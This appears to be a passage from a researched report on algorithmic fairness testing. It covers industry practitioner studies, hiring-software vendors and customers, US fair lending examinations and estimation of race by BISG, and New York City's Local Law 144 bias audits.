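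A company can also respond to pressure without testing anything. After the protests for racial equality in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police.

*Gender Shades* had advantages that other audits lack. Anyone could use the products, the right answers were easy to establish, and the results were simple enough to report in a headline. An outside researcher can't easily audit a bank's credit model or an employer's hiring software, because applicants' records and the model's scores are private. Most audits of AI systems have not had such clear effects, and auditors commonly report that companies don't carry out some of their recommendations.

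### Testing in case of a headline

The prospect of bad publicity can influence testing. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, studied 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The researchers interviewed a manager from each team, and seven of the teams then attended two 90-minute workshops to plan a fairness test of their own product. Each team thought of more groups of people than one test could cover, so they had to choose which groups to include.

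Many teams considered how a failure would look in public. One practitioner suggested thinking of it as "a headline in a newspaper". A chatbot developer wanted to catch offensive replies before a user posted one online and it went viral. Others thought of failures that had already embarrassed competitors. Teams have also become more systematic about complaints. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2023 onwards in which practitioners built internal databases of failures that users had reported.

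This is better than waiting for a scandal, which prompted many of the early tests in industry. But it favours groups whose complaints are likely to spread. Someone who doesn't use social media, or doesn't know that a model was involved, won't start a viral story.

Outside evidence can also help staff who already want to test. Several teams told Madaio and colleagues that their leaders wanted proof of unfairness before paying for a test, even though the teams needed the test to get that proof. An audit like *Gender Shades* gives these teams proof without using their budget.

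### What a customer can ask for

A customer can apply pressure more directly, by refusing to pay. Before buying hiring software, for example, an employer can ask for selection rates by sex, race and age, how many people the vendor tested, and how similar they were to the employer's applicants. The contract can require the vendor to repeat the test whenever it changes the model and to hand over the data the employer needs to run its own test. It can also let the employer leave if the vendor doesn't fix a large gap in selection rates.

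A few customers may be enough to make a vendor test. Suppose a test costs the vendor $60,000 and each customer pays $20,000 a year. In the first year, the vendor loses money if it tests to keep one customer, but comes out ahead if four would otherwise leave. It can then show the results to all its other customers at almost no extra cost. Because customers who didn't ask for the test can see the results too, each has a reason to leave the asking to others.

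Some vendors do expect buyers to care about fairness. Pymetrics, which sold software for screening job candidates, said it checked each new model against the four-fifths rule and retrained it until it passed. The company presumably advertised this check because employers can be sued over the people they reject. According to *Algorithm Audits*, a team led by Professor Wilson at Northeastern University examined the company's source code in 2020, mainly to see whether it tested and retrained its models as it said. The team also looked at whether someone could evade the check with malicious inputs and whether the system guarded against mistakes by staff. But an audit of the code can't show what impact ratio a particular employer will get with its own applicants.

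A customer may also accept paperwork instead of a test, such as the templates that one team in Nahar and colleagues' study filled in afterwards.

### Why customers may not ask

Employers often buy hiring software to save time. HTW Berlin's *When technology aids in personnel selection* opens with a typical sales promise to turn 500 or more applications into a top ten within minutes. Helena Mihaljević, the machine learning expert it features, found no explicit legal or practical standards for assessing whether such tools are fair. Without a standard, an employer that asks whether a product is fair has little basis for judging the answer.

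Buyers may also find the measures confusing. Sarkar and Liem, in *It's the most fair thing to do but it doesn't make any sense*, asked 17 professionals involved in hiring about five mathematical definitions of fairness, including how understandable and practical each one was. The title apparently reflects how one of them felt about a definition. A human resources manager who feels that way is unlikely to write the definition into a contract.

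Some customers don't seem interested. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) studied Jobindex, a recruitment agency that runs Denmark's largest job portal and employs Kaya. Its software compares the text of a job advert with more than 160,000 CVs and suggests candidates to the agency's recruiters, who contact those they like and encourage them to apply. The researchers interviewed 26 of the agency's staff, nine job seekers and representatives of five client companies.

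Kaya and Bogers interviewed fewer companies than they wanted. They asked the agency's sales staff to suggest clients who might be interested in fairness, but most of those clients had no time or did not want to take part. This is weak evidence of low demand, because a company can turn down a 45-minute interview and still ask hard questions about fairness when it buys something. But the sales staff suggested the clients they thought most likely to be interested, so other clients probably ask even less.

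The clients in this arrangement also have little chance of noticing a problem, because they see only the people who apply and never the software's suggestions. If the software ranked older candidates too low, a client would receive fewer applications from older people and might assume that few were looking for work.

Size matters too. The five companies had between 12 and 700 employees. A large vendor wouldn't lose much revenue if a charity with 12 employees left, and the charity probably has nobody who knows what to ask.

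### The vendor has the model and the deployer has the outcomes

Even when a vendor and a deployer both want to test, each may lack something they need to do it. The table shows a typical arrangement for hiring software, though contracts differ.

| Needed for testing and repair | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its training data and alternative versions | Yes | No |
| The model's scores for real applicants | Often | Often |
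| Applicants' sex, race and age | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Who got an interview or a job | Seldom | Yes |
| How well the people hired did at work | No | Yes |
| How well the people rejected would have done | No | No |

The employer can calculate an impact ratio from the applicants' groups and the decisions alone, so not having access to the model is a poor excuse for not measuring the gap. But if the ratio is 0.70, the employer can't find out which inputs caused it, retrain the model or look for a less discriminatory algorithm. It has to ask the vendor, change how it uses the scores, or stop using them.

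Madaio and colleagues studied several teams, including one at a vendor of software that picks out skills from CVs. A practitioner on that team said its hardest fairness problem was getting data that resembled the setting where customers used the product. Under the team's agreements with customers, collecting demographic data would require large changes to its systems or data-sharing policies, and the team was looking for a separate way to collect it. Other teams considered asking their own colleagues for demographic data, but one practitioner pointed out that this would cover only people who "type like us, talk like us".

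Researchers have the same difficulty. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that the data used in research on hiring algorithms describe how employers find and screen candidates, but not how they later select and evaluate them.

A vendor can avoid part of the problem by combining several customers' results, but the combined results can be misleading. Suppose two employers use the same model.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
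|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 460 of 1,200 (38%) | 436 of 1,200 (36%) | 0.95 |

The vendor can truthfully tell employer B that the model has an impact ratio of 0.95 across the vendor's customers. Employer B may then see no need to run its own test, although its women applicants are faring much worse than the men. Employer B can assume that the vendor has dealt with the problem, and the vendor can assume that employer B has.

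Many hospitals test predictive models bought from vendors, which they can do because they record both patients' traits and their outcomes. For hiring, HTW Berlin discusses a data trust that would include both vendors and their customers. A trusted third party could in principle combine the vendor's scores with the employers' outcomes and run the tests, without either side giving the other its data. Somebody would still have to pay for this, and customers would have to care enough to join.

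### Whose demand counts

Customers' demands may not help the people most at risk. One team in Madaio and colleagues' study built fraud detection software for companies that run money transfer platforms. The anti-fraud staff wanted a strict model, while the business side wanted a more flexible one that would not flag almost every client. The disagreement nearly became "a literal fight". The team eventually gave in to the business side, and its technical manager said that "the customer defines what is the best metric".

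Nobody consulted the people whose transfers the software might wrongly block. They probably benefited anyway, because a more flexible model blocks fewer honest people. But the customer's measure doesn't show which honest people are still blocked, and a low overall rate could hide a much higher one for a small group. The platform loses little business from that group and has no commercial reason to check for such a difference.

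Other teams also chose groups in ways that favoured large or profitable ones. One practitioner suggested multiplying the harm to each person by the share of users affected:

priority = harm per person × number of people affected

If one fault causes 1 unit of harm to each of a million people and another causes 20 units to each of 20,000, the first scores 1,000,000 and the second 400,000. The team therefore tests for the first, although each person affected by the second suffers 20 times as much. Ranking faults by these scores is a defensible way to reduce total harm, but it will nearly always put small minorities last. The teams also had to guess the harm per person, because many had no way to ask the people affected.

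Three of the seven teams considered how easy a problem would be to fix. One had quickly dealt with poor results for speakers of British English, a group that software companies don't usually neglect. Companies also ranked languages by commercial value and released products first in the most valuable markets. A product manager worried that speakers of a low-ranked language might get a useful feature two years late. Fairness tests did not seem to affect where the companies released their products next.

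These findings come from planning sessions, so they show how practitioners reason about priorities, not which tests they went on to run. Six of the seven teams worked on language products, and the practitioners often disagreed with each other. They cared about the people left out, and several wanted to consult experts or people from the groups concerned, but their employers gave them few ways to do so. None of the teams discussed the planning further in the two to six weeks between the two workshops, although the researchers had encouraged them to continue it.

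People who are harmed by a system but don't pay for it have little influence over its vendor. A job applicant doesn't choose the employer's software and can't cancel the contract. Applicants may not even know whether they were treated unfairly. Kaya and Bogers surveyed 246 people on Jobindex's panel of job seekers, and 74 said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work. They most often suspected that their age was the reason. Another fifth of those surveyed didn't know whether they had been treated unfairly, which shows how hard it is to tell from a rejection. The question covered job hunting in general, so the answers aren't evidence that Jobindex's software was unfair.

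The agency can't recommend candidates without their CVs, so job seekers could in theory withdraw them in protest, but few people who need a job will leave the country's largest job portal. They could instead complain to the employer and hope that it puts pressure on the agency. But to make a convincing complaint, an applicant would need to know how the software had treated other people, which usually requires somebody to have run a fairness test already.

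## What happens where regulators inspect for discrimination?

US lenders routinely test their models for discrimination. People who do this work say the main reason is that regulators can inspect a lender even if nobody has complained. But lenders don't have to adopt a fairer model when they find one, and some search mainly to have something to show regulators.

*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), by Black, Bogen and colleagues, is the first study of how lenders do this work in practice. The researchers contacted more than 100 people through their professional networks and referrals, and interviewed 35: eleven who were mainly engineers, ten who worked for third parties such as vendors, seven lawyers, and seven current or former regulators. The interviews describe lending around the time federal agencies began to withdraw from this kind of enforcement.

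### Inspection without a complaint

Two federal laws forbid discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other housing transactions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers every kind of credit. Courts have read both to prohibit disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. A rejected borrower can sue under these laws, much as a rejected job applicant can sue under Title VII.

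Lending differs from hiring mainly in who checks that firms obey the law. The EEOC almost always waits for someone to complain about an employer, whereas financial regulators also carry out routine inspections, known as supervision. Examiners visit a lender, ask how it makes decisions, and look at its data, policies and models. They can tell the lender to correct a weakness, and if the lender doesn't, the regulator can begin formal enforcement.

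The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), one of several federal agencies that examine lenders, began 28 fair lending examinations or targeted reviews in 2023, according to its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024). The CFPB decides where to look by assessing the risk of discrimination from complaints, whistleblowers' tips, past findings and mortgage data. That year it referred 18 matters to the Justice Department, as it must when it has reason to believe that a lender has a pattern or practice of discrimination. It announced only two enforcement actions for credit discrimination. Most of this work is confidential, which may be why researchers had studied it so little.

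The number of examinations varies a good deal. The CFPB began 32 in 2022, 146% more than in 2020, according to The WBK Firm's *CFPB Issues 2022 Annual Fair Lending Report*. That implies it began only 13 in 2020.

These rules apply to firms that lend to consumers, but not to vendors of credit scores. A bank may therefore be held responsible for a score it didn't build, much like an employer that buys hiring software.

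### How a lender tests a model

When a bank builds a model that predicts which credit card applicants will default, staff first rate the model's risk of discrimination. The more directly a model affects decisions about customers, the higher its rating, so models that approve or price loans get the most thorough tests. A model that forecasts calls to the bank's help line might get almost no testing.

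Staff then review the model's inputs. They rule out protected traits such as race, and ask whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They also check whether any input correlates with a protected trait closely enough that it could serve as a proxy. Lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs. Missed payments would presumably be green, because their connection to default is obvious. Yellow inputs need more analysis, and red ones can't go into a model.

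The bank also needs to know applicants' race to compare results between racial groups. Mortgage applicants can disclose it, but lenders generally don't have it for other loans. They estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / S

Here S is the sum of the same product over all races, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 50% are white and 10% belong to other groups. Suppose also that the applicant's area is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans, 1 in every 100,000 white Americans and 1 in every 100,000 members of other groups. The three products are in the ratio 1.6 to 0.5 to 0.1, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6/2.2, or about 73%. The bank can give the applicant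 a weight of 0.73 when it calculates the approval rate for Black applicants.

The CFPB published a paper in 2014 showing how to estimate race this way. Eight interviewees in *The Fair Lending Model* described the method as an industry standard. It lets lenders work around the lack of demographic data that stops many teams in other industries from testing.

However, the estimates can hide a large gap. For example, a bank might have 1,000 applicants, all either Black or white. Half are each estimated to have an 80% chance of being Black and the other half a 20% chance, and these estimates are right on average. If the bank approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants in each half, the true impact ratio is 0.71. The approval rates calculated from the estimates would be 56.4% and 63.6%, giving a ratio of 0.89, so the model would appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule when it doesn't.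 The calculation would be accurate only if Black and white applicants with the same estimated probability of being Black were equally likely to get a card.

Besides the impact ratio, participants mentioned two other ways lenders measure disparities. The standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and marginal effects show how much the chance of approval differs for members of a group. Lenders look for gaps that are both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

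One lender compares its model's predictions with past defaults instead. For example, if 12% of its Black borrowers and 6% of its white borrowers had defaulted, and the model predicted the same rates, the lender would consider the model low risk. This comparison can show that a model doesn't exaggerate past differences, but not whether another model would approve more Black applicants without losing more money. Past defaults may also partly reflect how lenders treated borrowers, since a loan with a higher interest rate is harder to repay.

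If the bank finds a disparate impact by its own standard, it often searches for a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA), an alternative model that performs about as well with smaller disparities. Most participants described a method called drop-one, in which staff remove one input, retrain the model and check the result, then put the input back and remove the next. A model with 30 inputs therefore yields 30 alternatives. The method works poorly for complex models because their inputs overlap. If a model uses both the number of credit cards a person has and their total credit limit, removing either one leaves much of the same information in the model.

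A few lenders search much more thoroughly, building thousands of candidate models with different designs and choosing the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original. Even then, a change that narrows the gap for one group may widen it for another. One engineer described having to consider a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups.

If a gap remains and the bank still wants to use the model, it prepares a written justification for the regulator. The document covers the model's inputs, performance and test results, any less discriminatory alternatives (LDAs) the bank found, and why it adopted or rejected them.

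### How complete is the testing?

Every participant who worked at a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated fair lending unit, and almost all thought regulators expected them to test. By contrast, five of the 31 practitioners who answered the question in the small 2022 survey said their employer had a defined process for fairness.

A lender can have a unit and a procedure for checking for discrimination and still leave models untested. One lawyer said that their firm saw little value in statistical tests of models built from ordinary credit data. The firm was confident that it could justify such models as common practice, and wasn't sure what it would change if it found a gap between groups.

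Examiners have also found weaker practices than most participants described. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes auto lenders whose models sometimes had more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had no process for adequately reviewing inputs before choosing them, and they kept any input that seemed to improve the model's accuracy without checking by how much. The CFPB doesn't name the lenders, and it writes "institutions" even when a finding may concern only one, so outsiders can't tell how common these failings were.

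### Examinations and lawsuits

Participants had little doubt that lenders run the tests because of regulation. One lawyer at a lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". A participant from a third party said that firms test "because they're afraid of regulation". This may help explain why practitioners surveyed by Ferrara and colleagues ranked fairness low in finance even though lenders test for it, since people can carry out a legal duty without considering it a priority.

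Black and colleagues conclude that examinations matter more than private lawsuits. The lawyer who mentioned legal risk said their institution worried more about regulators because it went through fair lending examinations "all the time". The institution searched for less discriminatory alternatives (LDAs) and documented the searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination.

The researchers present this as the general view, but both quotations that directly compare examinations with lawsuits come from that one lawyer. The conclusion is still plausible, because a rejected borrower, like a rejected job applicant, seldom has the evidence for a lawsuit, while an examiner can see every application. An examiner can also ask what tests the lender ran, so a lender that didn't test has to explain why, even if its model turns out to be fair.

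Leslie Sowers, a lawyer at Husch Blackwell who advises banks, described similar pressure in *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance* (Alix, 2025). Sowers said that under the Biden administration, examiners asked banks whether they were testing the results of their AI models, strongly recommended testing to those that weren't, and wanted a justification for any difference in outcomes.

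Lawsuits and examinations also reinforce each other. One lawyer said a fair lending team used news of other companies' settlements to argue for higher standards within its own company. An examination can lead to a lawsuit if the regulator refers the lender to the Justice Department.

Lenders may also leave out tests that examiners don't ask for. An engineer said that lenders mostly tested credit models for disparities by race and sex, although the law also covers religion, marital status, age and other traits. Lenders had little interest in working out how to test for the other traits, because regulators seemed satisfied.

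### When a lender rejects the fairer model

Fair lending teams can usually only advise, like many fairness teams at technology companies. The business side weighs the cost of changing a model against the risk of breaking the law. One engineer said company policy allowed an executive to decide that a less discriminatory alternative was not worth its cost, keep the original model and accept the legal risk. A lawyer at another institution didn't think regulators expected lenders to make unprofitable decisions.

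Teams therefore still rely on persuasion, even though the law supports them. One lawyer described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmother to know what the company was doing.

Much of the argument is about how much performance a lender should give up to make a model fairer. Few lenders have a fixed limit, so teams negotiate over each model. One participant called the question "the source of half of my misery in life". Many participants said their firms would accept almost no loss of performance, and a former regulator knew of several companies that would accept none.

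Some lenders measure performance with the KS statistic, which is the largest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who fall below the same score. If the gap is largest at a score that 70% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers fall below, KS is 0.50. A participant described model builders who had a baseline of 0.50 and would not consider alternatives at 0.49 or 0.48.

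The same participant pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it. A 5% fall would take KS from 0.50 to 0.475. A lender could therefore reject a fairer model with a KS of 0.48 and keep using the original until its KS fell below that.

Another participant said that model builders would often treat a change of one-millionth in AUC as meaningful. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Test data with 5,000 defaulters and 95,000 borrowers who repaid contain 475 million such pairs, so AUC changes by one-millionth if a single defaulter moves past 475 borrowers who repaid in the ranking. A lender has no good reason to reject a fairer model over such a difference.

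A similar dispute became public at Upstart, an online lending company. Upstart had paid the law firm Relman Colfax to look for fairer versions of its credit models, but the two disagreed over a change intended to benefit disadvantaged groups. Upstart said that it would make the model less accurate. Relman Colfax warned in its report that lenders might "rarely, if ever" adopt fairer models if those models had to perform exactly as well as the original, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

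Lenders may also overestimate how much predictive accuracy they would lose by making their models fairer. When CFPB examiners reviewed credit card lenders, they found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. They then used open-source software to search for alternative models with the same type of algorithm as the lenders' own. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well as the originals.

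The CFPB judged the lenders' own searches inadequate and told the lenders to improve them. It gives no figures for the disparities or the accuracy, and a model that looks good in an examiner's analysis might have problems in use. But the lenders could have run the same kind of search as the examiners with free software, and most would probably have found something worth considering.

### Keeping model builders away from the data

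Many lenders separate the people who build a model from those who test it for discrimination, and only the testers can use demographic data. This makes it harder to put race into a model and helps the lender defend itself against a claim of disparate treatment.

Examination rules may have encouraged the separation. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, issued by five federal regulators of banks and credit unions (the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve, OTS and NCUA), cover cases where a lender says its staff didn't know an applicant's race or sex. If the lender keeps records of such traits for that type of loan, examiners should assume that all its employees could have used them. The rule concerns decisions about individual applicants, but a cautious lender might well apply the same reasoning to people who build models.

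At some lenders, the builders can't see the test results either. An engineer said builders would hear only that they had to change the model, and wouldn't know how, so they had to go back and forth with the testers until something worked. Another participant thought a lender would need two complete modelling teams for this arrangement to work. One engineer had wanted data scientists to consider fairness while building a model. The testers took a long time to accept that they should even talk to someone from the business side, and the engineer eventually left, partly for this reason.

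Separation makes the tests more independent, and some lenders are trying to keep that benefit while still allowing some communication. At some firms, a team develops the best-performing model it can and only then tests it for disparate impact. Another lender gives builders a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it. Its lawyer worried that someone who tried 150 versions of a model could infer the demographic information.

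Fear of disparate treatment claims also keeps lenders using old methods. Researchers have developed ways to reduce disparities by using demographic data while training a model. Many lenders think the law forbids them to use such data at any stage of building a model, even to reduce discrimination. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading, but a lender's lawyers may not want to be the first to test the question in court. A former regulator said most companies go no further than dropping or changing inputs, although several participants thought this no longer worked for complex models.

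Leaving race and sex out of a model can also make a lender's prices less accurate. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) describes an audit of a US financial technology company, which found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. This suggests that the company charged women too much compared with men, given how likely each group was to repay. Adding race and sex to the model would correct such errors, but the researchers conclude that it would break fair lending law. It would also probably raise prices for Black borrowers, so it would not please everyone who wants fairer loans, even if it were legal.

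### Vague guidance

Lenders know that regulators want them to test, but regulators have told them little about how. The 2009 interagency procedures did not instruct examiners to plan examinations around disparate impact. The section headed "Disparate Impact and Credit Scoring Algorithms" is a single sentence instructing examiners to consult agency staff about possible disparate *treatment*.

Guidance on LDAs came late and often informally. The CFPB's annual report on its work in 2023 was the first to discuss them, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*. In June 2024, Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America were still asking the agency to put in a formal document what its staff had "already stated orally on multiple occasions" (*Statement on Obligation to Search for and Implement Less Discriminatory Algorithms*). They also wanted guidance on search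 techniques and fairness measures.

Lenders have responded in very different ways. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator wasn't sure they had ever seen two institutions test for bias and search for less discriminatory alternatives in exactly the same way.

Some lenders used the freedom to experiment. One engineer's firm searched many model designs and used demographic data only to judge how fair each trained model was. The firm's lawyers and compliance staff approved this because the data did not directly enter the models. Another engineer's firm used generative adversarial networks, which train two models against each other, and found them far more effective than drop-one. If regulators had required drop-one, they might have prevented both experiments.

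Other lenders used the same freedom to do very little. The engineer with regulatory experience said that many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of a search for a better model. A lender can run drop-one, reject every alternative that performs any worse, document this carefully for the examiner and release the original model with its disparities unchanged.

Such files are useful because a lender can defend a disparate impact by showing that its model meets a legitimate business need. One engineer said a lender could explain a lower approval rate for Black applicants by pointing to their lower credit scores and higher rate of default. That may be a good defence, but it doesn't show whether another model would predict default equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

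One of the study's authors, writing in Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, calls the worst cases "compliance theater" and thinks the outcome often depended on how hard individual employees were willing to fight within their firms. If so, vague guidance leaves borrowers' treatment partly to chance, since a lender may lose the one employee who insisted on a proper search.

Several participants wanted a clear limit on how much performance a lender should give up for fairness. One engineer said a number from the CFPB would make the job easier. A number could prevent lenders from rejecting fairer models over trivial differences in performance, but lenders might also treat it as the most they ever had to do.

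The history of BISG supports both sides of this argument. The CFPB's paper was unusually clear, and lenders widely adopted the method. But because regulators accept these estimates, lenders have less reason to ask borrowers about their race, which would give them better data. Regulators' approval can also make it harder to replace an old method. When an engineer proposed better methods, the fair lending team defended its existing ones as good enough, since admitting they needed improvement might suggest that the firm had not been complying. According to Elicitation, practitioners thought persuading regulators to accept a new method would take a lot of work and might attract more scrutiny.

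The CFPB's examinations of credit card lenders suggest a way to set a standard without prescribing a method. If examiners can find a fairer model with free software, they can reasonably expect a large lender to do at least as well, by whatever method it likes. This requires examiners who can build models, and the CFPB employed technologists to do so. An agency whose examiners only read documents will find it much harder to tell whether a lender has seriously searched for fairer models.

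### Would inspection work in other industries?

The interviews are good evidence that inspection leads large lenders to test, but they don't show what the same lenders would do without it. Black and colleagues did not study firms that regulators don't inspect, and relied on earlier research for the comparison. Elicitation acknowledges that nobody knows how lenders would have behaved under different rules.

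The study also left out smaller lenders and state regulators. A credit union with one compliance officer may be unable to build thousands of models, or even to run drop-one on a score it buys from a vendor. State regulators can also put pressure on lenders. Alix reports that in July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, partly over the disparate impact of its AI models. Earnest denied breaking the law. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature passed a bill in 2026 to step up the state's own enforcement. State pressure may therefore have contributed to some of the testing that participants attributed to federal examiners.

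Participants were describing their own work, and some had reasons to emphasise examinations. Regulators may like to think that their inspections matter, and vendors of testing services benefit if lenders believe that examiners expect tests. But participants also volunteered that executives reject fairer models and that searches can be for show. These admissions make the rest of their account more believable, because people who wanted to make the system look good would probably not have made them.

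Banks also differ from most companies. They have used statistical models to make lending decisions for decades, and many already have staff who check models for financial risk. Repayment gives them a clearer measure of success than employers get from job performance ratings, although neither banks nor employers find out how rejected applicants would have done. Regulators already inspect banks for financial soundness, so a fair lending examination adds to an existing system.

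Insurers, like banks, have money, data and long experience with statistical models. Yet one participant had not seen regular bias testing in insurance, and thought insurers would not do it unless required to. If that is generally true, resources and experience alone do not explain why banks test. But this was one person's impression, and the study did not set out to compare the two industries.

Inspecting employers would be harder than inspecting lenders, because employers are far more numerous and most have no staff who test models. A regulator could instead examine the vendors of widely used hiring software, though it would still need employers' data on outcomes. Either approach would also need enough examiners that companies could realistically expect an inspection. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, requires audits but has been weakly enforced.

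Even a well-run inspection system might lead companies to test more without making their decisions fairer. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* reported that a paper published by the Federal Reserve found that fair lending legal action reduced the gaps between Black and white borrowers in mortgage denials and in loans made. However, participants thought legal action influenced their daily work less than examinations did. To find out whether examinations also reduce disparities, researchers would need to compare lenders' decisions before and after examiners visited, which is difficult for anyone outside the agencies because supervision is confidential.

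## What happens when a law requires a bias audit but few check?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get a yearly bias audit (a fairness test by an outside party) of certain hiring software, but few have published one. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found 18 audit reports. The city relied mainly on complaints to find breaches, and job applicants can rarely tell when an employer has broken the law. An employer with an embarrassing result could easily be better off publishing nothing.

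### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021 and put the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) in charge of it. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes their main duties. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and they must post a summary of the latest results on their website. They must also tell candidates that they will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

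New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires auditors to test at least for disparate impact on the groups that employers already report on to the federal government. In practice, audits compare results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They don't have to cover age or disability.

The published summary must include impact ratios. The auditor compares groups' selection rates if the tool accepts or rejects people. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*. They object that such measures don't reflect how employers use the tools.

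For example, suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 550 men and 450 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But if scores follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups, an employer that interviews only the 100 highest scorers might see 63 men and 37 women, a ratio of 0.59. The ratio is lower because a small difference in average scores has a much larger effect near the top.

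The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be breaking federal law. The city expected publicity to help, because applicants could avoid employers with biased tools and employers would want fairer tools. But applicants have little choice, because an employer doesn't have to offer an alternative to the tool unless another law requires one, for example for an applicant with a disability. The audit also doesn't show whether a human reviewer would treat applicants better.

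### Who decides whether a tool is covered

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgement. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties. Suppose both choose whom to interview by combining a model's score with a recruiter's rating and a skills test. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and the rating and test 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the rating 40% and the score and test 30% each, so it doesn't need one unless it also lets the score overrule the recruiter. Applicants can't see these weights and have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt.

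Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the phrase "substantially assist", warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. The wording gives employers a reason to rely less on software, which some critics would welcome, but it also lets them avoid an audit by changing a few percentages.

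### Looking for the audits

Wright and colleagues wanted to know what a determined job applicant could find. They randomly sampled a list made up mostly of employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates or ranked among the top internship providers. The list also included employers from an earlier search for audits, which probably raised the number of audits they found.

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found. Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything, which produced two more audits.

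| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit report | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent directly to applicants.

The 373 employers without an audit report had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or have posted a report where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that obey the law but not those that break it. Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law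 did not apply to them, but outsiders could not check whether this was true.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and, by early November 2024, had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track job applications. Comparing the two figures overstates how many audits are missing, because not all such software scores applicants and some of the companies may not hire in New York. The gap still suggests that many employers either consider their tools exempt or don't publish audits.

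Some employers responded to the law by giving up the tools, even though nobody was enforcing it, Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Giving up the software removes any bias it had, but applicants may face as much bias from the people who replace it.

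### Why the published results look good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but the published audits probably aren't typical. Auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Another employer took its report offline before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The auditors didn't say how many clients had held back results, but employers with good results evidently have more reason to publish.

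Auditors are also allowed to omit ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because results for so few people are unreliable. The reports omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, and most of those were for Indigenous groups.

Many applicants also don't disclose their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits appeared to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but that the tools could often violate it once these applicants were included. Suppose an employer selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. Another 200 applicants didn't give their sex. If the employer selected 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women in that group, the true ratio would be 0.77.

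### What auditors could see

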